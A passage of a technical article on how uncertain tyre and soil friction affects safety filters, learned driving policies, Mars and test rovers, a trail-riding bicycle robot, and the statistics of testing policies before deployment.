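|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 34.5 m | None |
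| 45.5 m | 20.0 m | None |
| 35 m | 9.5 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 25.5 m | 0 m | 7.8 m/s² |

The filter lets the policy brake harder than required, but not more gently. A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly. The required braking never exceeds μ̂g while h is positive, so the car can always brake that hard if μ̂ is no higher than the true friction coefficient.

### What a wrong friction value does to the filter

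Suppose the same car approaches the wall on ice with μ = 0.3, while the filter still uses 0.8. The filter first commands braking 45.5 metres from the wall, but the car needs 68 metres to stop, so the filter has already allowed the actions that made a crash unavoidable. About half a second later, it commands more braking than the tyres can deliver. Its spare distance h stays positive until the car is 16 metres from the wall and still moving at 16 m/s. The car hits the wall at 12.6 m/s (45 km/h).

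With the values reversed, the filter starts braking 88 metres from the wall on a road where 25.5 metres would be enough. Where the driver can see only 50 metres ahead, it limits the speed to 17.2 m/s. A policy trained on dry asphalt constantly proposes higher speeds, so in practice the filter sets the speed.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of such errors for a car that has to stay on a track. Their filter uses a neural network V, whose inputs are the car's state, the shape of the track ahead and a friction value. V approximates how far from the track edge the car can stay throughout the next 12 seconds, even under the worst allowed disturbance. The filter uses V as h. It tests 129 candidate actions and, among those that meet a discrete version of the barrier condition, picks the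 one closest to the proposed action. If none meets the condition, a learned recovery policy takes over.

In simulation, the proposals came from a racing controller that the researchers had deliberately tuned badly, so that without the filter it left the track every time. They tried 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 runs each. Some of the results were:

| True μ | μ in the filter | Runs that left the track |
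|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm, but roughly 90% of runs failed when the error was 0.30 in either direction. The filter changed 92% of actions with its most pessimistic value and 60% with its most optimistic one.

The failures with pessimistic friction values differ from the wall example, where pessimism only slows the car down. Sahin and colleagues attribute them to cautious commands, which can take a car off the track when it has more grip than assumed. Their badly tuned controller probably made this worse, because the filter had to do most of the driving. On the more slippery road, overestimating friction was still much more dangerous than underestimating it.

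The researchers also ran the filter on a full-size electric car on dry pavement with μ = 0.92, and asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, often reversing the steering, and the car's centre of gravity never left the corridor. The car also stayed inside when the filter's μ was set to 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00. The failures in simulation began at 0.72 and 1.12, but the researchers did not test those values on the car.

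### Adding a margin for uncertain friction

One remedy is to make the filter safe for a range of friction values. Sahin and colleagues tested a version that uses the lowest V over all values of μ within 10% of the assumed one. On unfamiliar simulated tracks, it was 3% slower than the plain filter at μ = 0.92 and 8% slower at 0.6. Neither version left the track, but the band was always centred on the true μ, so the test shows how much the margin slows the car but not whether it helps when the assumed μ is wrong.

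Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, use a whole belief about μ instead of a band. Let Ψ be the probability that the car stays in its lane over a fixed future period, averaged over the belief. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

(E[Ψ_next] − Ψ)/Δt ≥ −a(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where ε is the accepted risk, Δt the time step and a a constant between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition with h = Ψ − (1 − ε), so the controller protects a probability instead of a distance.

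Wang and colleagues prove that the average of Ψ over all possible drives then stays at or above 1 − ε, provided that Ψ starts above this level and the controller always finds a permitted action. The guarantee also depends on the belief, since Ψ is a probability under the belief and not on the actual road. If ice has a 5% probability under the belief, a speed that is safe on dry asphalt but causes a crash on every icy road has Ψ = 95%, so the certificate allows it when ε = 10%.

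The tests simulated lane keeping with an MPC, not a learned policy. On icy roads with μ between 0.2 and 0.4, the certificate kept the safety probability above the required 90% even when the MPC planned only 10 steps ahead. Two other adaptive controllers failed to keep the car in its lane with 10 steps and needed 20.

A broader comparison covered 108 combinations of road, initial belief, sensor noise and lane width. The researchers excluded 71 of them because no method reached a safety probability of 30%. In the other 37, the certificate kept the car safer than the alternatives did at similar speeds. The excluded cases matter for a car that drives onto ice unprepared, because the theorem doesn't apply if the car is already in too much danger when the controller starts.

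The simulated estimator also received direct, noisy readings of μ, which ordinary cars can't obtain. Even with these readings, a confident wrong estimate can last for seconds. In one of the 108 combinations, the initial estimate is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the readings have a noise of 0.3. If the true μ is 0.35, the estimate is still about 0.63 after 36 readings, or about seven seconds.

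### A filter that uses the vehicle's response

The filter in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) limits sideslip, the angle between the direction a vehicle points and the direction it moves, without estimating μ. It compares the vehicle's predicted and measured motion and widens its margin when they differ. The margin is based on CVaR, so the barrier condition has to hold for the average of the worst 5% of predicted values of dh/dt. For a normal distribution, that average lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean.

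In simulation, a 45-tonne mining truck changed lanes twice at 54 km/h on a road whose friction varied irregularly between 0.3 and 0.8. The limit on sideslip was 8.6°.

| Filter | Largest sideslip | Typical path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0° | 29.7 m |
| Ordinary barrier function | 20.5° | 2.3 m |
| Barrier function with worst-case error bounds | 18.2° | 19.4 m |
| Liao and Yang's filter | 1.1° | 1.1 m |

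The ordinary barrier function stayed within the limit in a second test, where μ was 0.5 everywhere. This suggests that it failed in the first test because the friction varied, although the manoeuvre was also different. The filter corrected the actions of a conventional controller.

Liao and Yang put the chance of a violation at about 2% per step. At 20 steps a second, that allows one violation every 2.5 seconds on average, though a brief violation need not take the truck past its sideslip limit. The method suits sideslip because the truck's sensors can measure its motion as it begins to slide. It would help less when the truck is approaching a wall, where safety depends on grip that the truck has not yet used.

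### A predictive filter for a drifting car

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning and Control*, combined a predictive filter with a learned policy. Their simulated car has to drift along a curved path. Ten times a second, the policy outputs the curvature the car should follow and a corrected friction coefficient,

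μ_RL = μ_n + ε_μ

where μ_n is an initial guess and ε_μ is the learned correction. An MPC uses both outputs to calculate the steering and drive force for a steady drift.

The filter checks only the curvature. It chooses the curvature closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the car within 1.5 metres of the path and 0.2 radians of its direction over ten predicted steps, with a small penalty for abrupt changes. Its model is purely geometric and holds speed, sideslip and turning rate constant. Because the model doesn't include μ, the friction correction makes the drift controller more accurate but doesn't change the safety check. The filter therefore can't predict when the tyres will be unable to follow a curve it has approved.

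Adding the filter reduced the average distance from the path by 26% and the average heading error by 42%. The friction correction reduced the error in the drift by 11.5% compared with a policy that chose only the curvature, but path tracking became slightly worse. Early in training, the car still strayed more than 5 metres from the path despite the filter, and this ended the episode.

The policy earns reward for staying on the path, so it learns whichever μ_RL makes the controller track best. That value may differ from the road's actual friction because it can also compensate for other errors in the model. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues tested the policy on three unfamiliar tracks with different curvature, but they do not report a test with a sudden change in friction.

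### Building the limit into the policy's outputs

Action mapping places the friction limit between the policy's network and the car's controls during training as well as afterwards. In *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, the network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for how fast to turn the wheels. Together they form an arrow a with a direction and a length. The command that reaches the car is

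u = a · min(1, ρ/|a|)

where ρ is the longest arrow in that direction that keeps the car's total acceleration within μg. The researchers calculated ρ in advance for 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 directions, and the program interpolates between these eight million values.

On a simulated track, an ordinary policy penalized for exceeding the grip limit still exceeded it in an average of 252 training episodes. A learned correction layer reduced this to 123, and action mapping reduced it to zero. Action mapping also cut the best lap time from 47.3 to 36.9 seconds. According to the researchers, the penalty had made the ordinary policy stay too far below the limit, whereas a policy with action mapping can use all the available grip.

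The design nearly guarantees zero violations, because the mapping and the simulator use the same car model and the same μ. The simulated tyres also never slide, because their sideways force grows in proportion to the slip angle without limit. Friction is used only in a rule that ends the episode.

The mapping's μ is easy to change after training. When the researchers lowered it to 1.0, a policy trained at 1.15 stayed within the new limit on a series of tight corners and drove them more slowly. But they gave the mapping the new value, so they did not test an undetected loss of grip. If the mapping still used 1.15 when the road's μ was 1.0, the policy could demand up to 15% more force than the tyres can supply.

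Action mapping also lacks the look-ahead of a predictive filter, so it can't stop the policy from entering the next corner too fast.

### Stopping a balancing wheel safely

In *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a one-wheeled board whose built-in balance controller they could not change. A sliding weight makes the board speed up or brake, and a spinning flywheel turns it in short pulses. A pulse works only if its torque overcomes the static friction under the tyre, so too much friction keeps the board from turning. In the fitted model, the strongest pulse has a 64% chance of turning the board on wood treated with talc.

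A rule-based supervisor, not a learned policy, chooses between turning, driving and braking. It lets the board drive only while the predicted braking path stays inside a 5 by 4 metre arena and at least 0.6 metres from a person. The researchers compared three versions:

- The nominal version ignores static friction and assumes that the board stops from 0.35 m/s within 0.13 metres.
- The learned version uses models fitted partly to measurements, which put the same stop at 0.53 metres.
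- The robust version assumes the longest plausible stop, 0.63 metres, adds a margin for drifting off course and updates its estimate of the friction threshold after each pulse.

Each version attempted the same 500 simulated missions.

| Version | Completed safely | Safety violation | Ran out of time | Stopped safely and gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1.8% | 20.4% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Learned | 84.0% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
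| Robust | 92.6% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The nominal version's 20.4% violation rate understates the danger of its braking model, because the vehicle seldom managed to turn and so drove little. When the researchers gave a similar supervisor the strongest pulses but kept the short stopping distance, violations rose to 67.2%. Most of the robust version's improvement over the learned one also came from braking. Changing only the assumed stopping distance, to the longest plausible value, cut violations from 7.2% to 2.2%.

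Harwani and colleagues also derive a probability bound for the margin against drifting off course. If the board's heading wanders at random with a constant strength σ_w, its sideways displacement after braking over a distance d has a standard deviation of σ_w·√(d³/3). The margin is two standard deviations, about 15 centimetres for a stop of 0.63 metres. At any given point of the braking path, the board exceeds it with a probability of at most

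2[1 − Φ(2)] ≈ 4.6%

For several stops the probabilities add up, so the bound for five stops is 23%, and from 22 stops on it says nothing. It assumes that:

- the heading drift is random and its strength does not change
- the board's true response to the sliding weight lies within the assumed range
- successive stops are at least 3.3 seconds apart

The bound applies to each point of the path separately, not to the path as a whole, and it doesn't cover failed turns. The evidence for random drift is also weak, because the value of σ_w comes from five trials in which the heading changed in the direction of the commanded torque, which suggests a systematic effect.

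The assumption about the board's response matters most, because the researchers measured only part of that response. When they simulated boards outside the assumed range, the robust version's violations rose to 6–12%. They also tried a board that no value in the assumed range describes, because the position of the weight sets its acceleration instead of its speed. On that board, both the learned and the robust version violated the safety limits in at least 99% of missions.

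## Rovers and off-road vehicles

Rovers on loose soil face the same kind of structural error as the balancing board's supervisor. Sand shears, flows and piles up under a wheel, whereas an asphalt road stays in place while the tyre slips over it. A simulator that treats the ground as solid cannot reproduce the behaviour of sand with any value of μ.

### Slip, sinkage and soil strength

For a driven wheel on soil, slip is the share of the wheel's rolling speed that does not move the vehicle forward:

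s = (rω − v) / (rω)

It is 0 for a wheel that rolls without slipping and 1 for a wheel that spins on the spot. The slip ratio κ used earlier for cars divides by v instead, so it would be infinite for a stuck rover.

Traction on soil comes from the soil's resistance to shearing. Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension*, use a standard relation to simulate ERNEST, a 75 kg four-wheeled test rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL):

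τ = (c + σ tan φ)(1 − e^(−j/K))

Here τ is the shear stress on the wheel and σ is the pressure between wheel and soil. The cohesion c describes how strongly the grains stick together, and the internal friction angle φ describes the friction between them. The first bracket is the strength of the soil. The second accounts for the distance j that the soil must deform, on a scale set by K, before it delivers that strength.

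For a flat contact patch of area A under a load W, the greatest possible thrust divided by the load is

tan φ + cA/W

This ratio replaces μ, but it depends on the wheel and its load as well as on the soil. For M90, an artificial Mars soil with c = 2,000 pascals and φ = 35°, the ratio is 0.84 on Earth, assuming a contact patch of 130 cm² under each of ERNEST's wheels. On Mars, where the rover would weigh 62% less, the ratio would be 1.07 with the same patch.

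A wheel approaches this thrust only at high slip. If the patch is 10 cm long and the soil deforms steadily along it, ERNEST needs about 12% slip to climb a 10° slope of M90, 32% for 20° and 72% for 30°. These figures leave out the force needed to push through the soil, so real slip is higher.

Wheels also sink. The pressure needed to press a wheel of width b to a depth z is roughly

(k_c/b + k_φ)·zⁿ

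where k_c, k_φ and n are measured for each soil. With the M90 values, one of ERNEST's wheels at rest sinks about 7 millimetres. A spinning wheel can end up far deeper because it throws out the soil beneath it, and neither formula includes digging.

Bouton and colleagues' simulator doesn't track moving soil either, so each rear wheel meets untouched soil where a front wheel has just passed, and the rover can't dig itself into a rut. The researchers recognised this early as a significant gap between simulation and reality. The omission can also make the simulated task harder, since the rover can't flatten a sand ripple by driving over it. Simulators that track moving soil exist but are too slow for reinforcement learning.

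Tuning can partly hide such errors. The soil model assumes rigid wheels, while ERNEST's are flexible metal mesh. To match measurements of the rover's pull on dry sand, Bouton and colleagues had to raise the sinkage exponent n from 1.1 to 1.9, and they suspect the flexible wheels are the reason. The fitted value may therefore be wrong for a different wheel on the same sand.

### Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity

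Loose soil has trapped or stopped three NASA rovers on Mars. Human planners wrote the rovers' driving commands and conventional software carried them out, so these cases show the hazard of loose soil, not a failure of reinforcement learning.

Spirit broke through a crust in April 2009 and became embedded in the soft sand below, according to JPL's *Tracks in Path Out*. Trying to drive out made things worse, and on 7 May the team suspended driving because one wheel had stalled and others had dug in up to about their hubs, as JPL's *Mars and Earth Activities Aim to Get Spirit Rolling Again* reports. Engineers spent months testing escape manoeuvres on Earth, but Spirit never got out. The first attempt after this testing, in November, ended in less than a second because the rover sensed more sideways tilt than its limit allowed, according to JPL's *Tilt Parameters End First Extrication Drive*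 (2009).

On asphalt, a driver who releases the brake gets the grip back. On sand, the hole remains, and each further attempt can deepen it.

Spirit's twin, Opportunity, sank severely at Endeavour Crater even though its planners had chosen a conservative route from orbital images. In August 2014, Curiosity ran into slippery sand in Hidden Valley, a hollow about as long as a football field, and drove back out. Its wheels had slipped more than the team expected from driving a test rover on dunes in California, according to a statement quoted in Behind the Black's *Curiosity retreats from Hidden Valley*.

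The following May, the team steered Curiosity around some sand ripples onto ground that looked firmer but was also loose. Science Times' *NASA's Curiosity Rover Adjusts Route Up Mountain* (2015) reports that the rover stopped partway through four drives within a week when slip exceeded the limit set for the drive. Curiosity's planners also keep it off slopes of 15° or more.

### Planning with a distribution of traction

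A planner can avoid some of this ground if it has an estimate of the slip there. One approach is to train a neural network on images of terrain paired with the slip a vehicle experienced on it. For each patch of ground ahead, the network predicts a probability distribution over traction, the fraction of the commanded speed that the vehicle will achieve (1 − s).

Suppose a rover with a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s can cross 10 metres of sand or take a 20-metre detour over firm ground. Traction on the firm ground is always 0.9. On the sand it is 0.8 with 90% probability and 0.1 with 10% probability. A single average for the sand would hide the 10% chance of very low traction.

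| What the planner compares | Sand | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at average traction | 137 s | 222 s | Sand |
| Average time | 213 s | 222 s | Sand |
| CVaR of time, worst 10% | 1,000 s | 222 s | Detour |

The first row is too optimistic because travel time grows with the inverse of traction, so a rare bad patch adds far more time than a good one saves. If the vehicle got completely stuck in the bad case, the average time would be infinite, but the time at average traction would still be only 139 seconds.

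The predicted distribution is itself unreliable on terrain unlike the training data. *EVORA* (2023), a method for off-road robots, addresses this with evidential learning, in which the network also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction. In a common version of this technique, the planner uses the mixture

(n·p + n₀·q) / (n + n₀)

where p is the network's prediction, q is a cautious default and n is the amount of similar training data. Suppose the network predicts a 1% chance of near-total slip, the default is 20% and n₀ is 5. With n = 1,000 the mixture gives 1.1%, but with n = 5 it gives 10.5%. A planner that minimises CVaR then tends to avoid the unfamiliar patch, and the designer can add a separate penalty for low evidence.

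*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) also uses CVaR for planning. The planner grows a tree of random motions that the robot can physically carry out, picks a low-cost, low-risk route from it, and then refines that route by numerical optimisation. The paper reports that this reduced risk by more than about 97% in simulation and hardware experiments. Because risk is measured by CVaR, that figure depends on the accuracy of the terrain model and does not show how many fewer robots got stuck.

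*Fleet-To-Lab* (2026) trains slip estimators on about 9,000 samples from simulated rovers, most of them on lunar surfaces. Because mission planners prefer safe paths, few of the samples show high slip, just as everyday driving provides little data on ice.

Evidential learning helps much more with terrain that looks new than with terrain that looks familiar but behaves differently. Spirit's crust and the ground that stopped Curiosity in 2015 both contained loose material but looked firmer. If a network had seen many images of similar surfaces that held, it would predict good traction on this ground with high confidence. A planner therefore needs a second source of information, such as measured wheel slip.

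### Learned policies on sand and gravel

Three recent projects trained rover controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation and tested them on physical rovers: Bouton and colleagues' work, *Sim2Dust* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025) and *Explore Where It Matters* (Levy, Bouton and colleagues, 2026). They differ in how much of the ground's behaviour they varied.

| Project | Soil and friction in simulation | Other main variations | Physical test |
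|---|---|---|---|
| Orsula and colleagues | Mostly rigid ground | Gravity, delays, sensor noise, terrain shape | Small rover on basalt gravel |
| Bouton and colleagues | Fixed soil values; friction of rocks and steps 0.5–0.9 | Terrain shape, starting position, force-sensor noise | ERNEST on rocks, a step, sand ripples and a 20° slope |
| Levy and colleagues | Cohesion 1,800–2,200 pascals; n from 1.4 to 2.2; φ either 30–40° or fixed at 60° | Terrain shape, starting position | ERNEST on a 15° slope of damp M90 |

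Orsula and colleagues' rover had to follow a moving target at up to 25 cm/s. At that speed, the policy trained on one fixed terrain without randomization was off by 4.4 cm on average. Randomization reduced the error to 4.1 cm, and giving every simulated rover its own terrain reduced it to 3.6 cm.

The researchers then continued training with simulated soil particles. This took 82 hours on top of the original 17.5 and raised the error at top speed to 4.3 cm, though at 5 cm/s it fell from 2.3 to 2.2 cm. One probable reason for the higher error at top speed is that they could run only eight particle simulations at once, compared with 512 rigid ones, so the policy trained on much less varied data.

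Soil physics may still matter despite this success. A motion-capture system supplied the rover's exact position, so the policy could correct for slip without knowing its cause. The test also included no steep slope where the rover could dig itself in.

Bouton and colleagues ran a harsher slope test with ERNEST, a rover with two motorised joints between its front axle and body. The joints can shift weight between the wheels and swing the axle. In simulation, the policy learned a crawling gait that presses one front wheel into the soil as an anchor and pulls the body up behind it. The table shows the share of wheel travel that the physical rover lost to slip on the 20° slope.

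| Sand | Passive suspension | Learned controller with active joints |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 82% | 43% |
| Wet | 100% | 30% |

The learned controller also used 37% less energy per metre on dry sand, despite driving two more motors. Because the hardware and the controller both differed, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning.

The policy was trained with fixed soil values that did not cover wet sand. It probably still worked there because wet sand sticks together and holds an anchored wheel better, which suits the crawling gait. Soil weaker than the training soil would be a harder test. Even on the intended terrain, early versions of the controller could get stuck repeating the same motions on soft soil. Adding the current command to the policy's inputs reduced this problem.

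None of the three projects isolates the effect of varying ground friction. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) does so for a walking robot. The policy trained with friction randomization walked more stably on a real, slippery floor than the one trained without it.

### Learning a slope within five attempts

Levy and colleagues accept that the simulator will be wrong and correct it on site. Their method, TERRA, is an MPC that plans with a neural network trained on data from simulated reinforcement learning. As the rover drives, TERRA adjusts part of the network to reduce

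c₁‖ô − o‖² + c₂‖∇R ⊙ (ô − o)‖²

where ô is the predicted observation and o the actual one. The second term multiplies each error by how strongly the reward R depends on that quantity. An error in forward progress therefore counts for much more than an error in the height of a distant bump. A second network predicts where this loss will be large, and the planner adds a bonus for going there.

The tests deliberately used training that prepared the network poorly. One version included no slopes, and the other included slopes only on soil so strong (φ = 60°) that the rover could simply drive up. The simulated test slope had a φ of 25°, lower than any in training.

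| Preparation | TERRA, success on fifth attempt | Plain adaptation, success on fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No slopes | 91% | 61% |
| Strong soil only | 89% | 87% |

Targeted exploration clearly helped in the first case. In the second, it barely changed the success rate, although TERRA used about 10% less energy before its first success. On a harder task, crossing soft ripples, 72% of simulated runs still failed on the tenth attempt.

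The physical rover got trapped at first, whether it had trained on strong soil or without slopes. It reached the top by its third attempt after training on strong soil and by its fifth after training without slopes. The damp soil formed deep ruts, which the original simulator could not represent, so TERRA can partly make up for a structural error in the simulator as well as a wrong parameter.

### A bicycle robot on a mountain trail

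Trails on Earth combine loose ground with higher speeds. In November 2026, researchers at the Robotics and AI Institute and ETH Zurich described a self-balancing robot that rides a mountain-bike trail in Zurich (*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*). Six successful runs, totalling 946 metres, together covered the trail at an average speed of 3.26 m/s.

The researchers also trained a policy without any randomization or sensor noise. In simulation, it survived 95% of runs on the easiest trails, compared with 94% for a randomized policy, and 88% on the hardest, compared with 78%. But the physical robot vibrated strongly and fell immediately when it ran policies trained without randomization.

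The simulated comparison favoured the unrandomized policy because the test, like that policy's training, had all randomization switched off. Such a test can't show whether a policy will work in conditions that differ from its training. However, the falls don't prove that the policy needed friction randomization, because the researchers also removed random pushes, mass changes and sensor noise. The vibration suggests a problem with the sensors and motors more than with the ground.

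Friction remained a problem even for the randomized policies. Of 67 failed outdoor runs, 20 ended when a wheel slipped on dry gravel, usually in a tight corner or on a descent that sloped sideways. Only leaving the trail was a more common cause, with 23 cases. The researchers had chosen the friction range cautiously, but loose gravel also rolls and shifts under a tyre, which a friction coefficient doesn't describe.

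They found a flaw in how their simulator, Isaac Lab, draws friction values. It uses a static coefficient, which sets the force needed to start a slide, and a sliding coefficient, which sets the force during one. The standard routine draws both independently, here between 0.5 and 1.2. In half of all draws the sliding value is higher, and the routine lowers it to the static value. The simulated tyre then loses no grip when it begins to slide, so half of the policy's training worlds don't include that sudden loss.

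The researchers instead draw the sliding value first and then draw the static value between it and 1.2. This removes the pile-up of equal values, but it also makes the training ground less slippery:

| Sampling method | Draws with equal values | Average sliding friction | Sliding friction below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard routine | 50% | 0.73 | 27% |
| The researchers' method | Practically none | 0.85 | 14% |
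| Uniform over all valid pairs | Practically none | 0.73 | 27% |

The researchers rejected the last option because it favours low sliding friction, though that bias might have helped a robot that often falls on slippery gravel.

### What caution is worth without rescue

A car that overestimates grip may fail to stop. This is hardly a problem for a rover because it moves so slowly. At its top training speed of 0.2 m/s, ERNEST can stop within 7 millimetres even on a surface with μ = 0.3. The danger for a rover is getting stuck, since nobody on Mars can pull it out.

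Suppose a shortcut saves g days and getting stuck costs L days. The shortcut is worthwhile on average only if the probability of getting stuck is below

g / (g + L)

If an off-road vehicle on Earth would wait one day for a tow, a shortcut that saves two days is worth up to a 67% risk of getting stuck. For a rover that would lose the remaining 1,000 days of its mission, the limit is 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.2%, engineers would need about 1,500 crossings of comparable ground without getting stuck.

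By the same arithmetic, if an unnecessary stop loses one day, the rover should stop whenever continuing carries more than about a 0.1% risk of ending the mission. The rover has to apply this rule itself, because radio signals take roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and an operator can't intervene while the wheels are digging. JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Faces Its Toughest Climb Yet on Mars* explains that Curiosity's planners write its commands so that it stops if its wheels slip too much.

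Trial and error is a poor way to adapt in this situation. TERRA's bonus draws the rover toward places where its predictions fail, which can include soil that is about to form a rut. Unlike a rover on Earth, one that gets trapped on Mars might not get another attempt. Spinning a wheel to test the soil also uses up margin that can't be recovered, as did the tests on Saligrama's worn device.

Levy and colleagues show that their planner can stay within a safety limit while it explores. When they made it reject plans with more than 15° of predicted body roll, violations fell from 14.2% to 2.4% and the success rate hardly changed. A limit on sinkage would be harder to enforce, because the planner would have to predict ruts, which its simulator did not include.

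Stopping can also be unsafe. Bouton and colleagues point out that a rover may be lost if it stops in the wrong place in the permanently shadowed craters near the Moon's poles. A slip limit strict enough to keep a rover from getting stuck as Spirit did could strand it in one of these craters.

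## Testing before deployment and experience on winter roads

The arithmetic behind the rover's 1,500 safe crossings also limits what engineers can conclude from simulated drives before they let a policy control a car. In a simulator, they can repeat a dangerous approach thousands of times, changing only the friction, and study every crash without hurting anyone. But if the policy never crashes in these tests, they still can't conclude that it is safe at friction values they didn't test, or on real tyres that behave differently from the simulated ones.

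### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The probability that it passes all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If it does pass them all, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that remains:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call this bound the rule of three. After 10,000 simulated approaches without a crash, the upper bound is 0.03%, or one crash in about 3,300 approaches. At that rate, a car that made 50 such approaches a day would crash about once every 67 days. A single crash among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%.

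The tests must be independent. If the simulator's tyre formula is wrong, all 10,000 runs contain the same error, so they cannot show whether the simulator is accurate. The bicycle robot's policy without randomization, for example, did well in simulation, but the physical robot fell immediately.

The bound also applies only to the mix of friction values in the tests. If a share q of the simulated runs is icy, n runs include about nq icy ones. When all n runs finish without a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability on ice is therefore about 3/(nq). The table shows this for 10,000 crash-free runs and a region where 5% of real approaches are icy.

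| Icy share of the tests | Icy runs | Upper bound on crash probability on ice | Crashes on ice, as a share of all real approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.6% | Up to 0.03% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% | Up to 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | Up to 1.3% |
| 0% | 0 | None | Up to 5% |

All four campaigns completed 10,000 runs without a crash, so each gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall crash rate for its own mix of roads. The policy in the last campaign could still crash on every icy road. "Ice" is also too broad a category, because a policy that passes 500 tests at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.3 may still fail at μ = 0.1.

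### Certifying a policy from sampled environments

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend this kind of reasoning to a policy that has to work in many different environments. Each environment has its own hidden parameters, such as the wind on a particular day. The tester knows neither the parameters nor how often each value occurs, but can try the policy in a sample of environments. The method has five steps:

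1. Collect a sample of environments and divide it into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train the policy on the training set.
3. In each verification environment, record many runs and count how often each action led to each next state. Turn these counts into confidence intervals for the transition probabilities.
4. Calculate how well the policy performs if the true probabilities are the least favourable ones in the intervals. This gives a lower bound on its performance in that environment.
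5. Take the smallest of these lower bounds as the guaranteed performance.

The guarantee then states, with a chosen confidence, that the policy performs worse than this level in at most a fraction ε of new environments. In five of the six benchmark problems, Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 verification environments and obtained ε = 2.7% at 99% confidence. If they had known the performance in each environment exactly, their formula would give

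1 − 0.01^(1/300) = 1.5%

This is the rule of three's formula with 99% confidence instead of 95%. The remaining 1.2 percentage points allow for some of the lower bounds being wrong.

When Schnitzer and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 new environments per problem, performance fell below the guaranteed level in 0.2 to 0.5% of them. None of the six problems involved tyre friction.

A valid certificate of this kind can still allow many crashes. In one problem, a drone must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the guaranteed probability of success is 71%. The drone may fail in up to 29% of flights even in environments where the guarantee holds. The tester can get a higher guaranteed probability by discarding the worst verification environments, but discarding five raises ε to 5.2% and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. In a friction test, the discarded environments would probably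 be the icy roads.

For a car, an environment could be one road on one day. More runs on that road that day improve the estimate of the policy's performance there, but they don't lower ε, which depends on the number of environments. Lowering ε to 0.1% at 99% confidence takes at least 4,600 environments, so a test site that provides one new environment a day would need more than twelve years.

The guarantee holds only if the new environment and the sampled ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. The tester doesn't have to know that distribution, which is an advantage over choosing p(μ) by judgement, but the sample has to represent it. Tests on 300 days between May and October provide no guarantee for January. Tests on 300 roads during one freezing night are not independent, because the roads share the same weather.

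### Testing each friction value separately

Engineers can avoid assumptions about the weather by testing each friction value separately. For example, they could run a fixed set of manoeuvres at every μ from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. If 300 runs at a given value produce no crashes, then by the rule of three the crash probability there is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For all twenty bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each value needs about 600 crash-free runs, or 12,000 in total.

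The most useful result is the value of μ at which the policy starts to fail. In the 50-metre example, a policy that always approaches at 28.0 m/s fails below μ = 0.8, and one that approaches at 17.2 m/s fails below 0.3. Both would have a perfect record on dry asphalt. An operator can combine the measured crash probabilities f(μ) with local friction data p(μ) to estimate the overall crash probability,

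Σ p(μ) · f(μ)

and can repeat the calculation for another city or season without new tests.

The sweep should cover the whole friction range instead of stopping at the first failure below dry asphalt, because tall vehicles can tip over when friction is high. If the vehicle has a friction estimator or a safety filter, engineers should also vary the assumed μ separately from the true μ, as Sahin and colleagues did.

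Constant friction is not enough, because a policy can pass at every constant value and still fail when the surface changes. Suppose a car on a road with μ₁ brakes fully at the last safe moment, but the last x metres before the obstacle have a lower value, μ₂. When the car reaches the slippery patch, the square of its speed is 2μ₁gx. The patch can remove only 2μ₂gx, so the car hits the obstacle at

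√(2(μ₁ − μ₂)gx)

The approach speed cancels out, as long as the car started braking before the patch. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking a distance of x(μ₁ − μ₂)/μ₁ earlier. The table shows both results for μ₁ = 0.8 and μ₂ = 0.3.

| Length of the icy patch | Speed at the obstacle | Extra braking distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 16 km/h | 1.3 m |
| 5 m | 25 km/h | 3.1 m |
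| 10 m | 36 km/h | 6.3 m |
| 20 m | 50 km/h | 12.5 m |

A policy that brakes at the last moment crashes in all four cases, even if it is always given the exact friction under its tyres. The last column also shows that a modest margin is enough for short patches. A test report should therefore give both the longest patch the policy can handle and the constant friction value at which it starts to fail.

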